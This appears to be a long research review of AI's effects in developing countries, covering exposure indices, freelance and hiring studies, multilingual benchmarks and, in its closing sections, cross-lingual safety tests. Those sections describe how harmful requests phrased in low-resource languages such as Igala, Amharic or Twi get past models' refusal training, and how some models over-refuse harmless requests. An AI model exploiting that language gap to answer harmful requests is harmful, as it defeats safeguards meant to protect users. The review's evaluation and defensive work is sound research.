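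Even a clear success within income groups would support only the ranking of countries, and any index that scores office work highly would probably pass the same test. Comparing occupations within poorer countries would test the scores more directly. The World Bank's *From predictions to practice* reports that the ability-based index of Felten and colleagues correlates with AI use. Use is also more concentrated in middle-income countries, where two groups of workers account for nearly three-quarters of it, compared with just over half in high-income countries. The analysis leaves out low-income countries because it had too few observations. These countries produced less than 1 percent of ChatGPT's traffic in April 2025, according to the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025).

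The mix of jobs does seem to affect AI use within the United States, where income and internet access vary much less than they do worldwide. Anthropic found that states with more computer and mathematical professionals use Claude more. Similar data for the states of India or Nigeria would be more useful here than another comparison of countries. *The Delegation Divide* (2026), an index of work that people could hand over to AI agents, does use some data from within countries. Its household surveys, from countries including Brazil, Colombia and Mexico, allow separate results for informal workers. But its measure of adoption is again Claude use per adult in each country, which does not separate informal workers from others.

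### Freelance work after ChatGPT

Governments care about exposure scores mainly because of how AI may affect jobs. Some of the largest estimated losses for workers in developing countries are in online freelancing, where clients hire people abroad for tasks such as translation, design and coding.

Betai and Chen (2026), in *Automation without Borders*, studied a large freelance platform from January 2022 to December 2024. Most clients were in the United States, Australia and the United Kingdom, and 91 percent of transactions crossed a border. The researchers had a GPT model rate how well generative AI could do the work for each of more than 2,700 skills with little human input. They repeated this 100 times per skill and averaged the ratings to measure exposure. They used a difference-in-differences design to compare how demand for more and less exposed skills changed after ChatGPT's release.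 The design controls for permanent differences between skills and for weekly changes that affect all skills equally.

For a skill with average exposure, the number of contracts going to developing countries fell by 34 percent and their total value by 43 percent. One slide puts the fall in value at 53 percent, but this seems to be a change in logarithms that the researchers did not convert to a percentage. The coefficient of −0.82 multiplied by an exposure of 0.65 is −0.53, which corresponds to a fall of about 41 percent.

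These figures compare an average skill with a hypothetical skill that has no exposure, so they do not mean that the platform lost a third of its contracts. Even the lowest-scoring skill, organising flash mobs, scored 1.3 out of 10. If clients moved some of their budgets to less exposed skills, the estimated loss would include that shift. The least exposed skills are also an odd comparison group, since they include obsolete products such as Google Wave alongside firefighting and sculpture. The data begin less than a year before ChatGPT's release, when the pandemic boom in online work was fading. If that slowdown affected coding and writing more than other work, the estimate would include some of it as an effect of AI.

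Other research supports the direction of the result, though not its exact size. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) cites a study in which demand for freelance skills that AI can replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20 to 50 percent, while demand for skills such as machine-learning programming held steady or grew.

Betai and Chen found no effect on workers in developed countries. This is a problem for using one exposure score everywhere, because the same skill had different results depending on where the worker lived. Low exposure in poor countries would also suggest the opposite pattern. Clients may have been sending the cheaper, more routine tasks to developing countries, which would fit the study's finding that continuing clients bought fewer contracts but paid more for each.

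The losses were uneven among freelancers too. Those who stayed had 37 percent fewer jobs but earned 41 percent more per job, so their total earnings did not change significantly. The number of active workers fell by 35 percent, and the top 1 percent increased their share of jobs and earnings by 17 to 20 percentage points.

Some freelancers outside English-speaking countries may have gained ground. *Levelling the playing field*, from the National University of Singapore, reports that non-native English speakers lost less work than native speakers after ChatGPT's release, and that their total earnings improved by 5.5 percent relative to native speakers'. Fluent non-native speakers also formed more connections with clients in high-income countries. These findings need not contradict Betai and Chen, since some non-native speakers live in rich countries such as Germany, and nearly 94 percent of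 the workers in their data have English as their primary language.

Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, found that on Upwork, another large platform, client demand in the more exposed job categories came to depend less on workers' skills and experience and more on price. This could help a cheaper freelancer in Dhaka win work from one in Denver, but it could also push down what both can charge.

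### Job adverts in rich and poor countries

Studies of ordinary employment give a different result from the freelance data. AMRO's *Who Takes the Hit?* (2026) used 555 million online job adverts from 84 countries between 2021 and mid-2025. In high-income countries, adverts for occupations that AI could more easily replace fell by 5.8 percent relative to other occupations, and the effect grew over time. In middle- and low-income countries, the effect was much smaller and not statistically significant.

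The researchers controlled for overall exposure to generative AI, as Liu, Wang and Yu had done in an earlier study of American adverts. This matters because AI may help someone do an exposed job. They also controlled for how sensitive occupations are to interest rates, which rose sharply in the same period.

The weak result for poorer countries could mean that employers there have replaced little work with AI so far. It could also mean that online adverts are a poor record of hiring where people find jobs through relatives or by asking at workplaces. Half of the 84 economies are high-income, and the World Bank cautions that the data do not fully represent the others.

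An average for all these countries can also hide the ones most at risk. Among countries with similar incomes, AMRO's study found larger losses where people used AI more, had more schooling and spoke better English, and where digital services made up a larger share of trade. Several of these conditions apply to parts of India and the Philippines.

The World Bank analysed hiring by about 196,000 firms in South Asia. After ChatGPT's release, an increase in AI exposure from the 25th to the 75th percentile was associated with a 1.6 percent fall in job adverts. Monthly listings fell by about 20 percent for the most exposed white-collar occupations, where AI can readily substitute for workers. The effects were larger in firms with international connections than in local firms, especially in affiliates of multinationals. Exposure scores therefore seem to predict hiring better where employers are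 closely tied to rich countries.

American studies have found losses among entry-level graduates, software developers and clerical workers, although economists still dispute the net effect on employment. A study of Chinese job adverts from 2018 to 2024 found a similar pattern, with disproportionate losses in entry-level jobs, highly paid jobs and jobs for educated workers, especially in larger and richer cities. The same kinds of workers may therefore be at risk in a middle-income country as in the United States, even if the average effect differs in size.

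Job adverts are weaker evidence about young people's employment than employment records, though. A firm that stops advertising for juniors may keep the ones it has, and firms often cut entry-level hiring first in any slowdown. Some of the American research uses payroll data, which show who is employed. China's adverts can't show whether its graduates found other work, and results from its large cities are probably a poor guide to Ghana.

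### Call centres and other exported services

Outsourced business services employ about 1.3 million people in the Philippines according to the World Bank, or nearly 2 million according to Hiru News, which puts the industry at more than 8 percent of GDP. About 70 percent of the work comes from North America. In India, outsourcing employs nearly 6 million people and produces about 7 percent of GDP.

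Murugan and colleagues cite research in which an AI assistant helped call-centre workers resolve 15 percent more issues per hour. At that rate, a centre could handle the same number of calls in 13 percent fewer working hours. It might instead win more business because each call costs less, or lose all its business if the client switches to a fully automated system. IESE Insight's *Will AI upend the offshoring of global knowledge work?* argues that AI could reverse decades of offshoring, but the studies reviewed by the World Bank have conflicting findings on whether AI increases offshoring, reduces it or has no measurable effect. Of this evidence, the South Asian adverts are the most relevant to India's back offices, but they don't cover the Philippines.

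A national exposure index includes call-centre workers but doesn't record whom they work for. Suppose one woman in Manila answers calls for a Philippine bank and another for an American bank. They have the same occupation code and score, but American wages and technology will largely determine what happens to the second woman's job, so slow adoption in the Philippines gives her little protection. American task scores may also describe her job better, because an American client sets the tasks. Fixed scores are therefore less likely to overstate exposure for exported services than for domestic office work. Forecasts that lower the risk to exported services because local firms use little AI could be much too optimistic.

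### Money sent home by migrants

AI exposure in rich countries can also affect families elsewhere through remittances, the money that migrants send home. Murugan and colleagues use Tajikistan as their main example. Its own exposure is 0.222, lower than in about four-fifths of the countries studied, but remittances equalled 47.9 percent of its GDP in 2024. In 2021, about 79 percent of its remittances came from Russia, where exposure is 0.298. The researchers estimate that remittances from Russia alone equal 37 percent of Tajikistan's GDP. This estimate applies Russia's 2021 share to the 2024 total, so it misses any change since 2021 in where Tajiks go to work.

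After accounting for remittances, the researchers put Tajikistan's exposure at 0.300, higher than in about three-quarters of countries. This is almost the same as Russia's own exposure, so it seems to reflect the countries the money comes from more than Tajik incomes as a whole. GDP doesn't include remittances, which would make up about a third of the total if they were added to it. Scoring that third at 0.300 and the rest at Tajikistan's own 0.222 gives about 0.25, close to the middle of the range.

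Even 0.25 is probably too high, because it assumes that a Tajik migrant has the same exposure as the average worker in Russia. Migrants who lay bricks or drive vans score much lower than Russian accountants. The same problem affects estimates for Honduras, Guatemala and El Salvador, where remittances equal about a quarter of GDP and more than 80 percent come from the United States. AI could still reduce this income indirectly, for example if American office workers lost their jobs and stopped paying for building work and cleaning. Estimating that risk would require data on the jobs migrants hold and on who pays for their work.

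## Capability tests in languages other than English

Exposure scores are based on the assumption that a model can draft a letter or check an invoice as well in Amharic as in English. Benchmarks in other languages test that assumption, though most began as English tests.

### Three ways to move a test

Capability tests in other languages usually start from MMLU, an English multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. Researchers can translate its questions by machine, pay people to translate them, or collect new questions locally. Each method can change what the test measures. In an invented example, the English question asks what a maize farmer should spread on acidic soil, and the correct option is lime.

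| Version | What may happen to the question | What a correct answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | The software uses the word for the fruit, so no option is right | Very little, because the model had to guess what the English said |
| Human translation | The translator uses the word for the mineral | The model understands the language and knows the standard foreign advice |
| Local question | An agricultural college asks what nearby smallholders can afford, and marks wood ash as correct | The model also knows local practice |

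*Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025) notes that machine translation tends to introduce more errors in languages with less digital text. Translated tests therefore tend to be worst in the languages where people most need good ones. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which machine-translated tests overestimated, rather than underestimated, how well models handle some low-resource languages. One possible reason is that a stiff, literal translation stays close to English, which models handle best.

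Professional translators have translated MMLU into 14 languages, including Swahili and Yoruba, but even a perfect translation keeps the original content. *Global MMLU* (2024) found that 28 percent of MMLU's questions require culturally sensitive knowledge, and that model rankings changed depending on whether the test included those questions.

Many languages also have very few tests. In an audit of 51 multilingual benchmarks, *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) found that 36 percent of the languages appear in only one data set. If that data set is faulty, researchers have no other results to check against.

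### The gap between English and African languages

*African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) examines which African languages researchers should include in AI safety benchmarks, using models' performance in English as the baseline. It considers how much text exists in each language, how well models translate into it, how many people speak it, and whether a country where people speak it has a national AI policy.

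Fifteen African languages, including Hausa, Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba, are rated "fully ready". Another 10, such as Xhosa and Twi, are "mostly ready", and 33, such as Wolof and Tigrinya, are "emerging". Nearly all of Africa's other languages are rated as needing "foundational support" because they are missing from FLORES-200, a widely used translation test.

A clinic planning a chatbot can't assume that models work well in a language rated "fully ready". The researchers also prompted GPT-4o in many languages and checked which language it replied in. It often failed to reply in Sotho, although both Northern and Southern Sotho are in the top category. The rating also counts a national AI policy in a language's favour, but such a policy doesn't by itself improve a model's Igbo.

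The report's most detailed scores come from AfroBench-Lite, which has seven tasks in 14 African languages. The full AfroBench has 15 tasks and covers 64 languages, according to *AfriqueLLM* (2026). The table shows the results for GPT-4.1, which did best of the models on African languages.

| Task | English | African average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out what a user wants | 87.8 | 84.4 | 3.4 |
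| Identifying a text's topic | 89.7 | 84.8 | 4.9 |
| Reading comprehension | 73.9 | 64.8 | 9.1 |
| MMLU questions | 71.4 | 60.2 | 11.2 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 88.5 | 67.5 | 21.0 |
| Mathematics | 82.4 | 59.9 | 22.5 |
| Translation into the language | 73.1 | 47.3 | 25.8 |
| Average | 81.0 | 67.0 | 14.0 |

The model's scores fell only a little when it had to sort a sentence into a category, and much more when it had to reason or write. The average score of Gemma 3 27B, which anyone can download, fell nearly twice as much as that model's, from 79.5 to 52.6. *AfriSyCo* (2026) reports that IrokoBench, a human-translated test in 17 African languages, also showed large gaps.

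Some English baselines look wrong. GPT-4.1 scored 73.9 on reading comprehension in English, while Gemma 2 9B, which did worse on all the other tasks, scored 93.7. Llama 4 scored 25.0, about what guessing would produce with four options. The marking software may have missed correct answers that were in an unexpected format. If it missed more of them in English than in African languages, the true gap in reading is wider than nine points.

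Models tend to do better in languages with more text online. Across the 14 languages, the amount of text in a large web collection had a rank correlation of 0.85 with GPT-4o's performance at identifying topics, and 0.64 with its performance at translation. Azime and colleagues treat these figures with caution because they cover so few languages.

### Whether newer models have closed the gap

GPT-4.1 is well behind the models of late 2026. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 94.0 percent on Global MMLU across 42 languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa. The model also averaged 93.0 percent on a test in English and ten Indian languages.

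These averages can hide serious weaknesses, and the card gives no scores for individual languages. If three of the 42 languages scored only 80 percent and the other 39 averaged 95.1, the overall average would still be 94. Anthropic assessed the gap between English and several low-resource languages in its earlier system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so separate results are possible.

Where results by language are available, the gap between languages has narrowed but not closed. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a documentation page from 2025, compares five models on the professionally translated MMLU. The weakest model's results are 80.1 percent for Hindi and 46.1 percent for Yoruba, a gap of 34 points. The strongest model's are 96.7 and 78.9 percent, a gap of 18 points.

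Multiple-choice tests probably make the remaining gap look too small, because a model can choose an answer without writing in the language being tested. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) had models translate texts through a sequence of languages and back. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 93.0 on sequences of high-resource languages and 79.4 on low-resource ones. The next-best model on the low-resource sequences scored 64.4, and GPT-OSS-120B fell from 79.0 to 27.8. An error at any step lowers the final score, so the score doesn't show which language caused the error. *M-GATE* (2026) tests languages more directly, using sentences that professional linguists wrote around points of grammar that English lacks. Its 30 languages include Kinyarwanda and Dzongkha.

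*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026), the widest recent test, has more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages from 86 countries, mostly taken from local school, university, professional and licensing exams. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest average score, 79.7 percent, followed by GPT-5.5 with 77.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 with 74.5.

Gemini's scores varied widely by language. It scored 94 percent in Turkish, 92 percent in Gujarati and 91 percent in Nepali, so models can do well in languages spoken in poorer countries. But it scored only 46 percent in Ga and 45 percent in Ewe, both spoken in Ghana, and 25 percent in Tangale, spoken in Nigeria. In Oromo, one of Ethiopia's largest languages, it scored 23 percent, slightly below the 25 percent expected from guessing.

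Romanou and colleagues warn against comparing these scores because each language has different exams, so the differences don't reflect language ability alone. Gemini also scored only 32 percent in Galician, a language of north-western Spain that is close to Portuguese. A leading model should be able to read Galician, so the questions or the answer key are probably at fault. The same could be true of the Oromo exams. Still, bad exams are unlikely to explain all the low scores, because scores were low in several languages of Ghana and Nigeria.

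Larger models may not narrow the gap between English and other languages either. Among models with published sizes, the bigger ones scored higher on questions that have the same answer everywhere, but the researchers found no reliable evidence that their gap was smaller.

### Knowing the language but not the country

A model can write excellent Swahili and still answer questions about tenancy law or crop pests as if the user were in America. Romanou and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to translate every question into English and sort it into one of four types, in order to separate language ability from local knowledge. The table shows the results for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

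| Type of question | Example | Original language | English translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer everywhere | A law of physics | 81.1% | 75.5% |
| Answer depends on local rules | The voting age | 77.7% | 69.7% |
| Well-documented fact about a place | A major war | 86.4% | 81.7% |
| Fact found mainly in local sources | A traditional instrument | 75.2% | 63.3% |

Even in the original language, Gemini was 11 points less accurate on facts found mainly in local sources than on well-documented ones, and Claude Opus 4.7 was 16 points less accurate. How well a model knows what English-language reference works contain about Ghana is therefore a poor guide to how well it knows what Ghanaians know.

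All four leading commercial models did better on local questions in the original language than in English, while most of the open models did worse. One explanation is that asking a question in Telugu helps a strong model recall facts it learned from Telugu text. But Gemini also scored 5.6 points lower in English on questions with the same answer everywhere, and local facts can't explain that gap. Faulty translations probably caused much of it, and some of the larger gap on local questions. Language and linguistics is the biggest subject in the collection, and a question about Twi spelling, for example, may make no sense in English.

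Faulty translation also makes it harder to identify facts that models don't know in any language. On 14 percent of the questions about local facts, 23 models taken together did no better than guessing in either language. The share was 34 percent in Ghana and 30 percent in Nigeria. The researchers think the knowledge is most likely missing from current models. However, if GPT-5.5 reads Ga badly, its English version of a Ga question may be wrong, and a model could fail both versions while knowing the answer. On about half of Ghana's questions in this group, the models did significantly worse than guessing. They may share a false belief about Ghana, but some of the official answers may also be wrong.

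Questions about local rules are the most relevant to professional work. INCLUDE-2.0 has about 15,000 questions on law, 13,000 on medical sciences and 7,000 from vocational and licensing exams. None of its 29 subjects is agriculture, although farming is the main work in many poor countries. *EuraGovExam* (2026) uses real civil-service exams from Japan, Korea, Taiwan, India and the European Union, so India is the only poorer country in it.

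The scores on local rules probably overstate how well models answer users' questions, because the test prompt named the country. Prescribing rules, for instance, differ among Spanish-speaking countries, and INCLUDE-2.0 has Spanish questions from 20 countries and territories. If a nurse in Bolivia asks about a prescription without mentioning Bolivia, the model has much less information about which country's rules apply. Exams also supply four possible answers, which patients and clients do not. Field trials are needed to show whether a model that passes a medical exam helps patients.

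### Speech, mixed languages and the cost of tokens

People who can't read easily, or who have only a basic phone, need AI systems that understand speech. *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (2025) lists two large speech benchmarks, ML-SUPERB, which covers 143 languages, and FLEURS. Both test whether software can identify the language and transcribe the words, which is only the first step towards a useful answer. Suppose a voice service transcribes 85 percent of questions correctly and the model answers 80 percent of those correctly. Only 68 percent of callers are then sure to get a correct answer to the question they asked. (These figures are invented.)

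Mixed language is another difficulty. A trader in Nairobi may ask a question that uses Swahili and English in the same sentence, but exam boards normally write each paper in one language, so exam results are weak evidence about how a model would handle her question. Standard tests can also omit established contact languages. FLORES-200 omits Nigerian Pidgin, which Azime and colleagues describe as the most widely spoken language in Africa, and they had to make an exception to rank it.

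Models are also more expensive to use in some languages, because the same content takes more tokens. Tokens are the words or fragments into which a model breaks text, and developers usually choose them by how often they occur in a large collection of text. Common English words therefore tend to be single tokens, while a word in a language with little text in the collection may take several. Azime and colleagues suspect that this splitting is why models translate poorly into Amharic, which has its own script, but they did not test the idea.

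Companies that build on a model usually pay for each token. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, a clinic's chatbot that handles 10,000 messages a month, each taking 200 tokens to read and 300 to answer in English, would cost $136 a month. If the local language needs 2.5 times as many tokens (an invented figure), the bill would be $340. The extra $204 is about twice the monthly national income per person in a country at the upper limit of the low-income group. A cheaper model would reduce both bills, but the clinic would still pay 2.5 times as much as an English-speaking one for the same service. Its patients would also wait longer for each answer, because the model has to produce more tokens.

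### What an English score supports

A headline score in English is most useful for choosing which models to try first. On INCLUDE-2.0, the ranking of models in an individual language had a median correlation of 0.95 with the overall ranking. But the models ranged from small ones that run on a laptop to the best commercial systems, and almost any test would put models that different in roughly the right order. Choosing between the leading models is harder. Gemini 3.5 Flash came first overall but was the most accurate in only 55 of the 91 languages, though in many of the others its gap to the top model was small enough to be chance. In Oromo, the correlation with the overall ranking was 0.007, as one would expect if every model was guessing.

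Rankings also transfer less well when the local test covers different knowledge. Thellmann and colleagues compared 29 models on machine-translated MMLU and on tests written in five Nordic and Baltic languages. When the local test covered a similar curriculum, roughly 95 percent of model pairs ranked in the same order on both tests. For facts about Sweden, only about 75 percent did, where chance would give 50 percent. The Swedish test was the only one without multiple-choice answers, which may explain part of the difference. Agreement could well be lower in Wolof, which has far less text than Swedish.

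The level of an English score is much less informative, and is useful mainly for rejecting models. A model that fails a mathematics test in English is unlikely to pass it in Wolof, but a high English score doesn't show that the model will work in Wolof, as GPT-4.1's 22-point average loss in mathematics shows. A high score is even weaker evidence that the model knows Senegalese law, which a mathematics test doesn't cover in any language.

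A ministry or clinic can get a rough idea of how well a model handles its language from leaderboards that publish results by language. *The AI Language Proficiency Monitor* (Pomerenke, Nothnagel and Ostermann, 2025) presents one that covers up to 200 languages. This leaderboard relies largely on familiar benchmarks such as MMLU, so it can't replace a few hundred questions from the ministry's or clinic's own work, with answers that local professionals have checked.

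## Safety tests that put the same request in different languages

A model that answers questions less accurately in Hausa than in English may also refuse harmful requests less reliably in Hausa. Researchers test this by sending a model the same requests in both languages. Until recently they mostly chose languages with plenty of digital text. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 studies published by June 2025. Chinese appeared in 22 of the studies' datasets and French in 19, but only 7.7 percent of the datasets included a language with virtually no digital text.

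### How a paired test works

If the model and the request stay the same, and the translation is good, a difference in refusal rates should come from the language. Suppose testers send a model 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in English, then the same 200 requests in another language. (The numbers are invented.)

| | English | Other language | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 90% | 60% | −30 points |
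| Harmless requests refused | 5% | 25% | +20 points |
| Harmful minus harmless | 85 points | 35 points | −50 points |

In the other language the model refuses fewer harmful requests and more harmless ones, so it is both less safe and less useful. The last row combines the two errors into a measure that some researchers call refusal selectivity. If the test included only harmful requests, a model that refused everything in the other language would look perfectly safe.

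In 2023, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 79 percent of requests translated into low-resource languages but to less than 15 percent of those in high-resource languages, as Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues report in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026).

### Refusals in African and Asian languages

One of the larger recent tests, *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026), gave three small open models 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each of 23 languages. It grouped the languages by their share of the text in Common Crawl. The low-resource languages, with less than 0.1 percent each, are Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

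On average, the models refused 87.9 percent of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9 percent in medium-resource languages such as Hindi and Arabic, and 43.9 percent in low-resource ones. They refused only 9.8 percent of harmless requests in the low-resource group, so most of their errors there were failures to refuse harmful requests. Qwen 2.5 was an exception in Yoruba, where it hardly distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. It refused 43.5 percent of the harmful requests, its highest rate in any low-resource language, but also 39.8 percent of the harmless ones.

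The ranking of the three models changed much less than their refusal rates. In high-resource languages, Gemma 2 refused 94.5 percent of harmful requests, Qwen 2.5 85.6 percent and Llama 3.1 83.5 percent. In low-resource languages, Gemma was still first, with 70.3 percent, while Llama (32.5 percent) moved slightly ahead of Qwen (28.8 percent). A ministry that compared Gemma with Qwen in English or French might think they were almost equally safe, but the gap between them grows from about 9 points in high-resource languages to more than 40 in low-resource ones.

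Commercial models can also have large gaps between languages. *LSR* (Faruna, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in January 2026 with 14 harmful requests in English and in each of four languages spoken in Nigeria. The model refused about 90 percent of the requests in English, 55 percent in Yoruba, 50 percent in Igbo, 40 percent in Hausa and 35 percent in Igala, which has about 2 million speakers. The refusal rates in the Nigerian languages were 35 to 55 percentage points lower than in English. Faruna defines the loss as a proportion of the English rate, which would be 61 percent for Igala, but the published figure of 0.55 is the simple difference between the two rates.

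These pairs are less closely matched than those of Aziz and colleagues, because the English requests were plain while the others put the same intent in a local cultural setting. Faruna thinks language matters more than the setting, but the published rates can't separate the two effects. The sample is also very small. With 14 requests, a single response changes the rate by 7 points, and 5 refusals out of 14 are compatible with a true rate of about 16 to 61 percent. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between English and Igala, but it could easily explain the order of the four Nigerian languages.

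Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) ran a much larger test, *IndicSafe*, in South Asian languages. They wrote 500 requests in English about subjects such as caste, religion, politics and health, including 125 harmless ones. Native speakers translated them into 12 languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Odia and Nepali. Ten models were given every request in every language, producing 60,000 responses. GPT-4o then labelled each response as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous.

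The labels agreed across languages in only 12.8 percent of cases. The paper describes this as different safety judgments "in nearly 90% of cases when the language changes", but a case counts as agreement only if all 12 labels are the same. A model that gave its usual label 84 percent of the time in each language, independently, would give 12 matching labels for only about 12 percent of requests. On a looser measure, consistency across languages ranged from 58 percent for Mistral 7B to 85 percent for Grok-3.

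Disagreement is also not always a safety failure. GPT-4o's instructions allowed it to label a response "safe" if it contained an appropriate refusal, but "refusal" was also a separate label. A model that declined the same request in Hindi and Odia could therefore get different labels even if both responses were acceptable.

About 19 percent of all responses were unsafe, but the share was 1 percent for Grok-3, 3 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, 21 percent for GPT-4o Mini and 50 percent for Qwen 1.5. Refusal of harmless requests also varied widely by model and language. Mistral refused 61.6 percent of them in Punjabi and 24 percent in Odia, Qwen refused 33.6 percent in Hindi, and Llama 4 refused 23.2 percent in Telugu.

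Responses were safe more often in Hindi and Marathi than in Odia, Kannada and Punjabi, which fits the pattern of better results in languages with more text. But all 60,000 responses were in the 12 South Asian languages, so the study can't show how safety in any of them compares with safety in English.

### Why refusal training stays tied to English

A language model first learns from text in many languages, but developers then train it to refuse harmful requests, using examples and human ratings that are mostly in English. Faruna cites earlier research in which training on human ratings reduced harmful output by about 45 percent in high-resource languages but only 20 percent in low-resource ones.

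The difference has two main explanations. The model may not recognise a request in Amharic as harmful, or it may recognise the harm but fail to refuse. Refusal rates are the same in both cases, so researchers have looked at what happens inside the model.

Each layer of a model turns a request into a long list of numbers. Researchers average these numbers over many harmful English requests, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the model's internal space that earlier research linked to refusal. If refusal training carried over fully to Twi, harmful requests in Twi would shift the numbers as far in this direction as English ones do.

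Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, measured how much of this English signal remains in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They used Google Translate to translate an existing English set of harmful questions, and native speakers corrected the results. The same speakers then wrote a localised version of each prompt. The share of the signal that remains is:

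(r_English · r_other) ÷ (r_English · r_English) × 100

Here r_English is the difference between harmful and harmless requests in English, r_other is the same difference in the other language, and the dot multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. A score of 100 means the whole English signal remains, and 0 means none does. A negative score means harmful requests shift the model slightly the opposite way. The table shows results for the literal translations, measured at each model's sixteenth layer.

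| Model | Twi | Hausa | Amharic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 5.8% | −1.6% | −7.4% | 27.3% |
| Mistral | 3.7% | −0.6% | 2.1% | −7.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 8.6% | 1.0% | −1.2% | −1.1% |

Less than 10 percent of the signal remains in 11 of the 12 model-language pairs, and half of the scores are negative. The exception is Llama in Swahili. Native speakers who read the models' answers also found that Llama refused somewhat better in Swahili. Localising the prompts made little difference to most of the scores.

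Oppong and colleagues also compared the literal and localised prompts within each language. The similarity between them was at least 0.95 in every case, where 1 means an identical direction. The researchers conclude that the models represent what the requests mean but do not connect that meaning to refusal. For example, Mistral answered a harmful request in coherent Swahili, so it evidently understood the language in that case.

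But the similarity score is weak evidence of understanding. The two versions of a prompt share a subject and often many words, and the researchers subtracted the same harmless prompts from both. Even a model that understood very little Twi might therefore represent the two versions almost identically. The score also compares Twi with Twi, so it can't show that the model interprets a harmful request the same way in Twi as in English.

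Aziz and colleagues have stronger evidence that models often detect harmful requests without refusing them. They calculated a harmfulness direction from ten high-resource languages and used it to score requests in the other 13. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85 percent of the time. This was true even in some languages where the model refused less than a quarter of harmful requests.

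But harmful requests scored lower overall in low-resource languages. As an invented example, suppose a model tends to refuse requests that score above 5. In English, harmful requests score about 8 and harmless ones about 2. In Khmer, they score 4 and 1, so the model could still tell them apart but would refuse neither. When the researchers artificially strengthened the harmfulness signal, refusals in low-resource languages rose, and these languages needed a larger boost than high-resource ones.

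This experiment shows that the signal affects refusal, which the correlations reported by Oppong and colleagues can't show. It doesn't prove that a weak signal causes every failure, because a strong enough boost can make a model refuse harmless requests too. The models, especially Qwen, still answered some harmful requests after the boost.

The two studies' results seem to conflict. Llama's negative score for Amharic in the table means that harmful requests scored lower, on average, than harmless ones, whereas Aziz and colleagues found that scores separated the two far better than chance in every language. But their study used different prompts, took the direction from ten languages instead of English alone, and used the most informative layer in each model, which for Llama was the tenth instead of the sixteenth. The claim that almost none of the refusal signal survives may therefore depend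 on where and how researchers measure it.

The largest model in either study has 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), so the results are weak evidence about larger models. Oppong and colleagues add that developers did not specifically train models of this size to refuse in African languages. The tests may only show how models behave in these languages without such training. An earlier finding that one refusal direction works in every language is also hard to extend to these languages. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) notes that only one of the 14 languages used for that finding, Yoruba, was truly low-resource.

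### Whether the gap remains in newer models

These studies cover commercial models from 2024 and 2025 but none of the leading models of late 2026. Developers' own reports give some idea of how newer models behave. In 2025 Anthropic ran its short set of single-request safety tests for Claude Opus 4.1 only in English, according to its *Claude 4 1 System Card*. A year later, its standard tests covered Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian.

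*Section 8*, an outside summary of the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model gave harmless responses to 97.84 percent of harmful requests, with minimal differences between these seven languages. The model refused 0.06 percent of harmless requests.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives each result as a single figure for all seven languages. Claude responded harmlessly to 99.53 percent of harmful requests when it had the Claude app's standard instructions, and to 94.67 percent without them. It refused 0.34 percent of harmless requests with the instructions and none without them.

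The combined figure still limits how large the gap can be. If each language had the same number of requests, and every failure in the app happened in Hindi, the rate for Hindi would be 96.7 percent. Without the app's instructions, the rate for Hindi could be as low as 63 percent by the same calculation, although such an extreme split is unlikely. The result without the app's instructions matters to a clinic or ministry that builds its own chatbot on the model, because it has to write its own instructions.

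None of the seven languages is low-resource by Aziz and colleagues' cutoff. In the older models they tested, the refusal rate for harmful requests was only 9 points lower in medium-resource languages than in high-resource ones, but 44 points lower in low-resource languages. A model could therefore do about equally well in all seven of Anthropic's languages and still do badly in Amharic or Igala. Its good results in Hindi are encouraging for its use in India, but they are weak evidence of how it would behave in Ethiopia.

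### Ways to improve refusals in more languages

If a model already has a usable signal of harm, adjusting when it refuses could take far less data than retraining it. Aziz and colleagues tried this with a small classifier that takes the model's internal numbers as input. If the classifier labels a request harmful, their method strengthens the harmfulness signal. Otherwise, it removes the signal. They set it up with data from high-resource languages, plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each low-resource language. The table shows averages for the six low-resource languages.

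| Model | Harmful requests refused, before and after | Harmless requests refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 70.3% → 90.8% | 10.1% → 11.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 28.8% → 62.7% | 13.5% → 20.2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 32.5% → 48.0% | 5.9% → 6.5% |

This nearly closed Gemma's gap with high-resource languages, but Llama still answered about half of the harmful requests. The local examples were essential for Llama, whose selectivity fell when the classifier used only high-resource data. The method hardly changed the models' scores on a general knowledge test and added about 2 percent or less to their response time. It requires access to a model's internal numbers, so a health ministry could use it with an open model but not with a commercial one it reaches over the internet.

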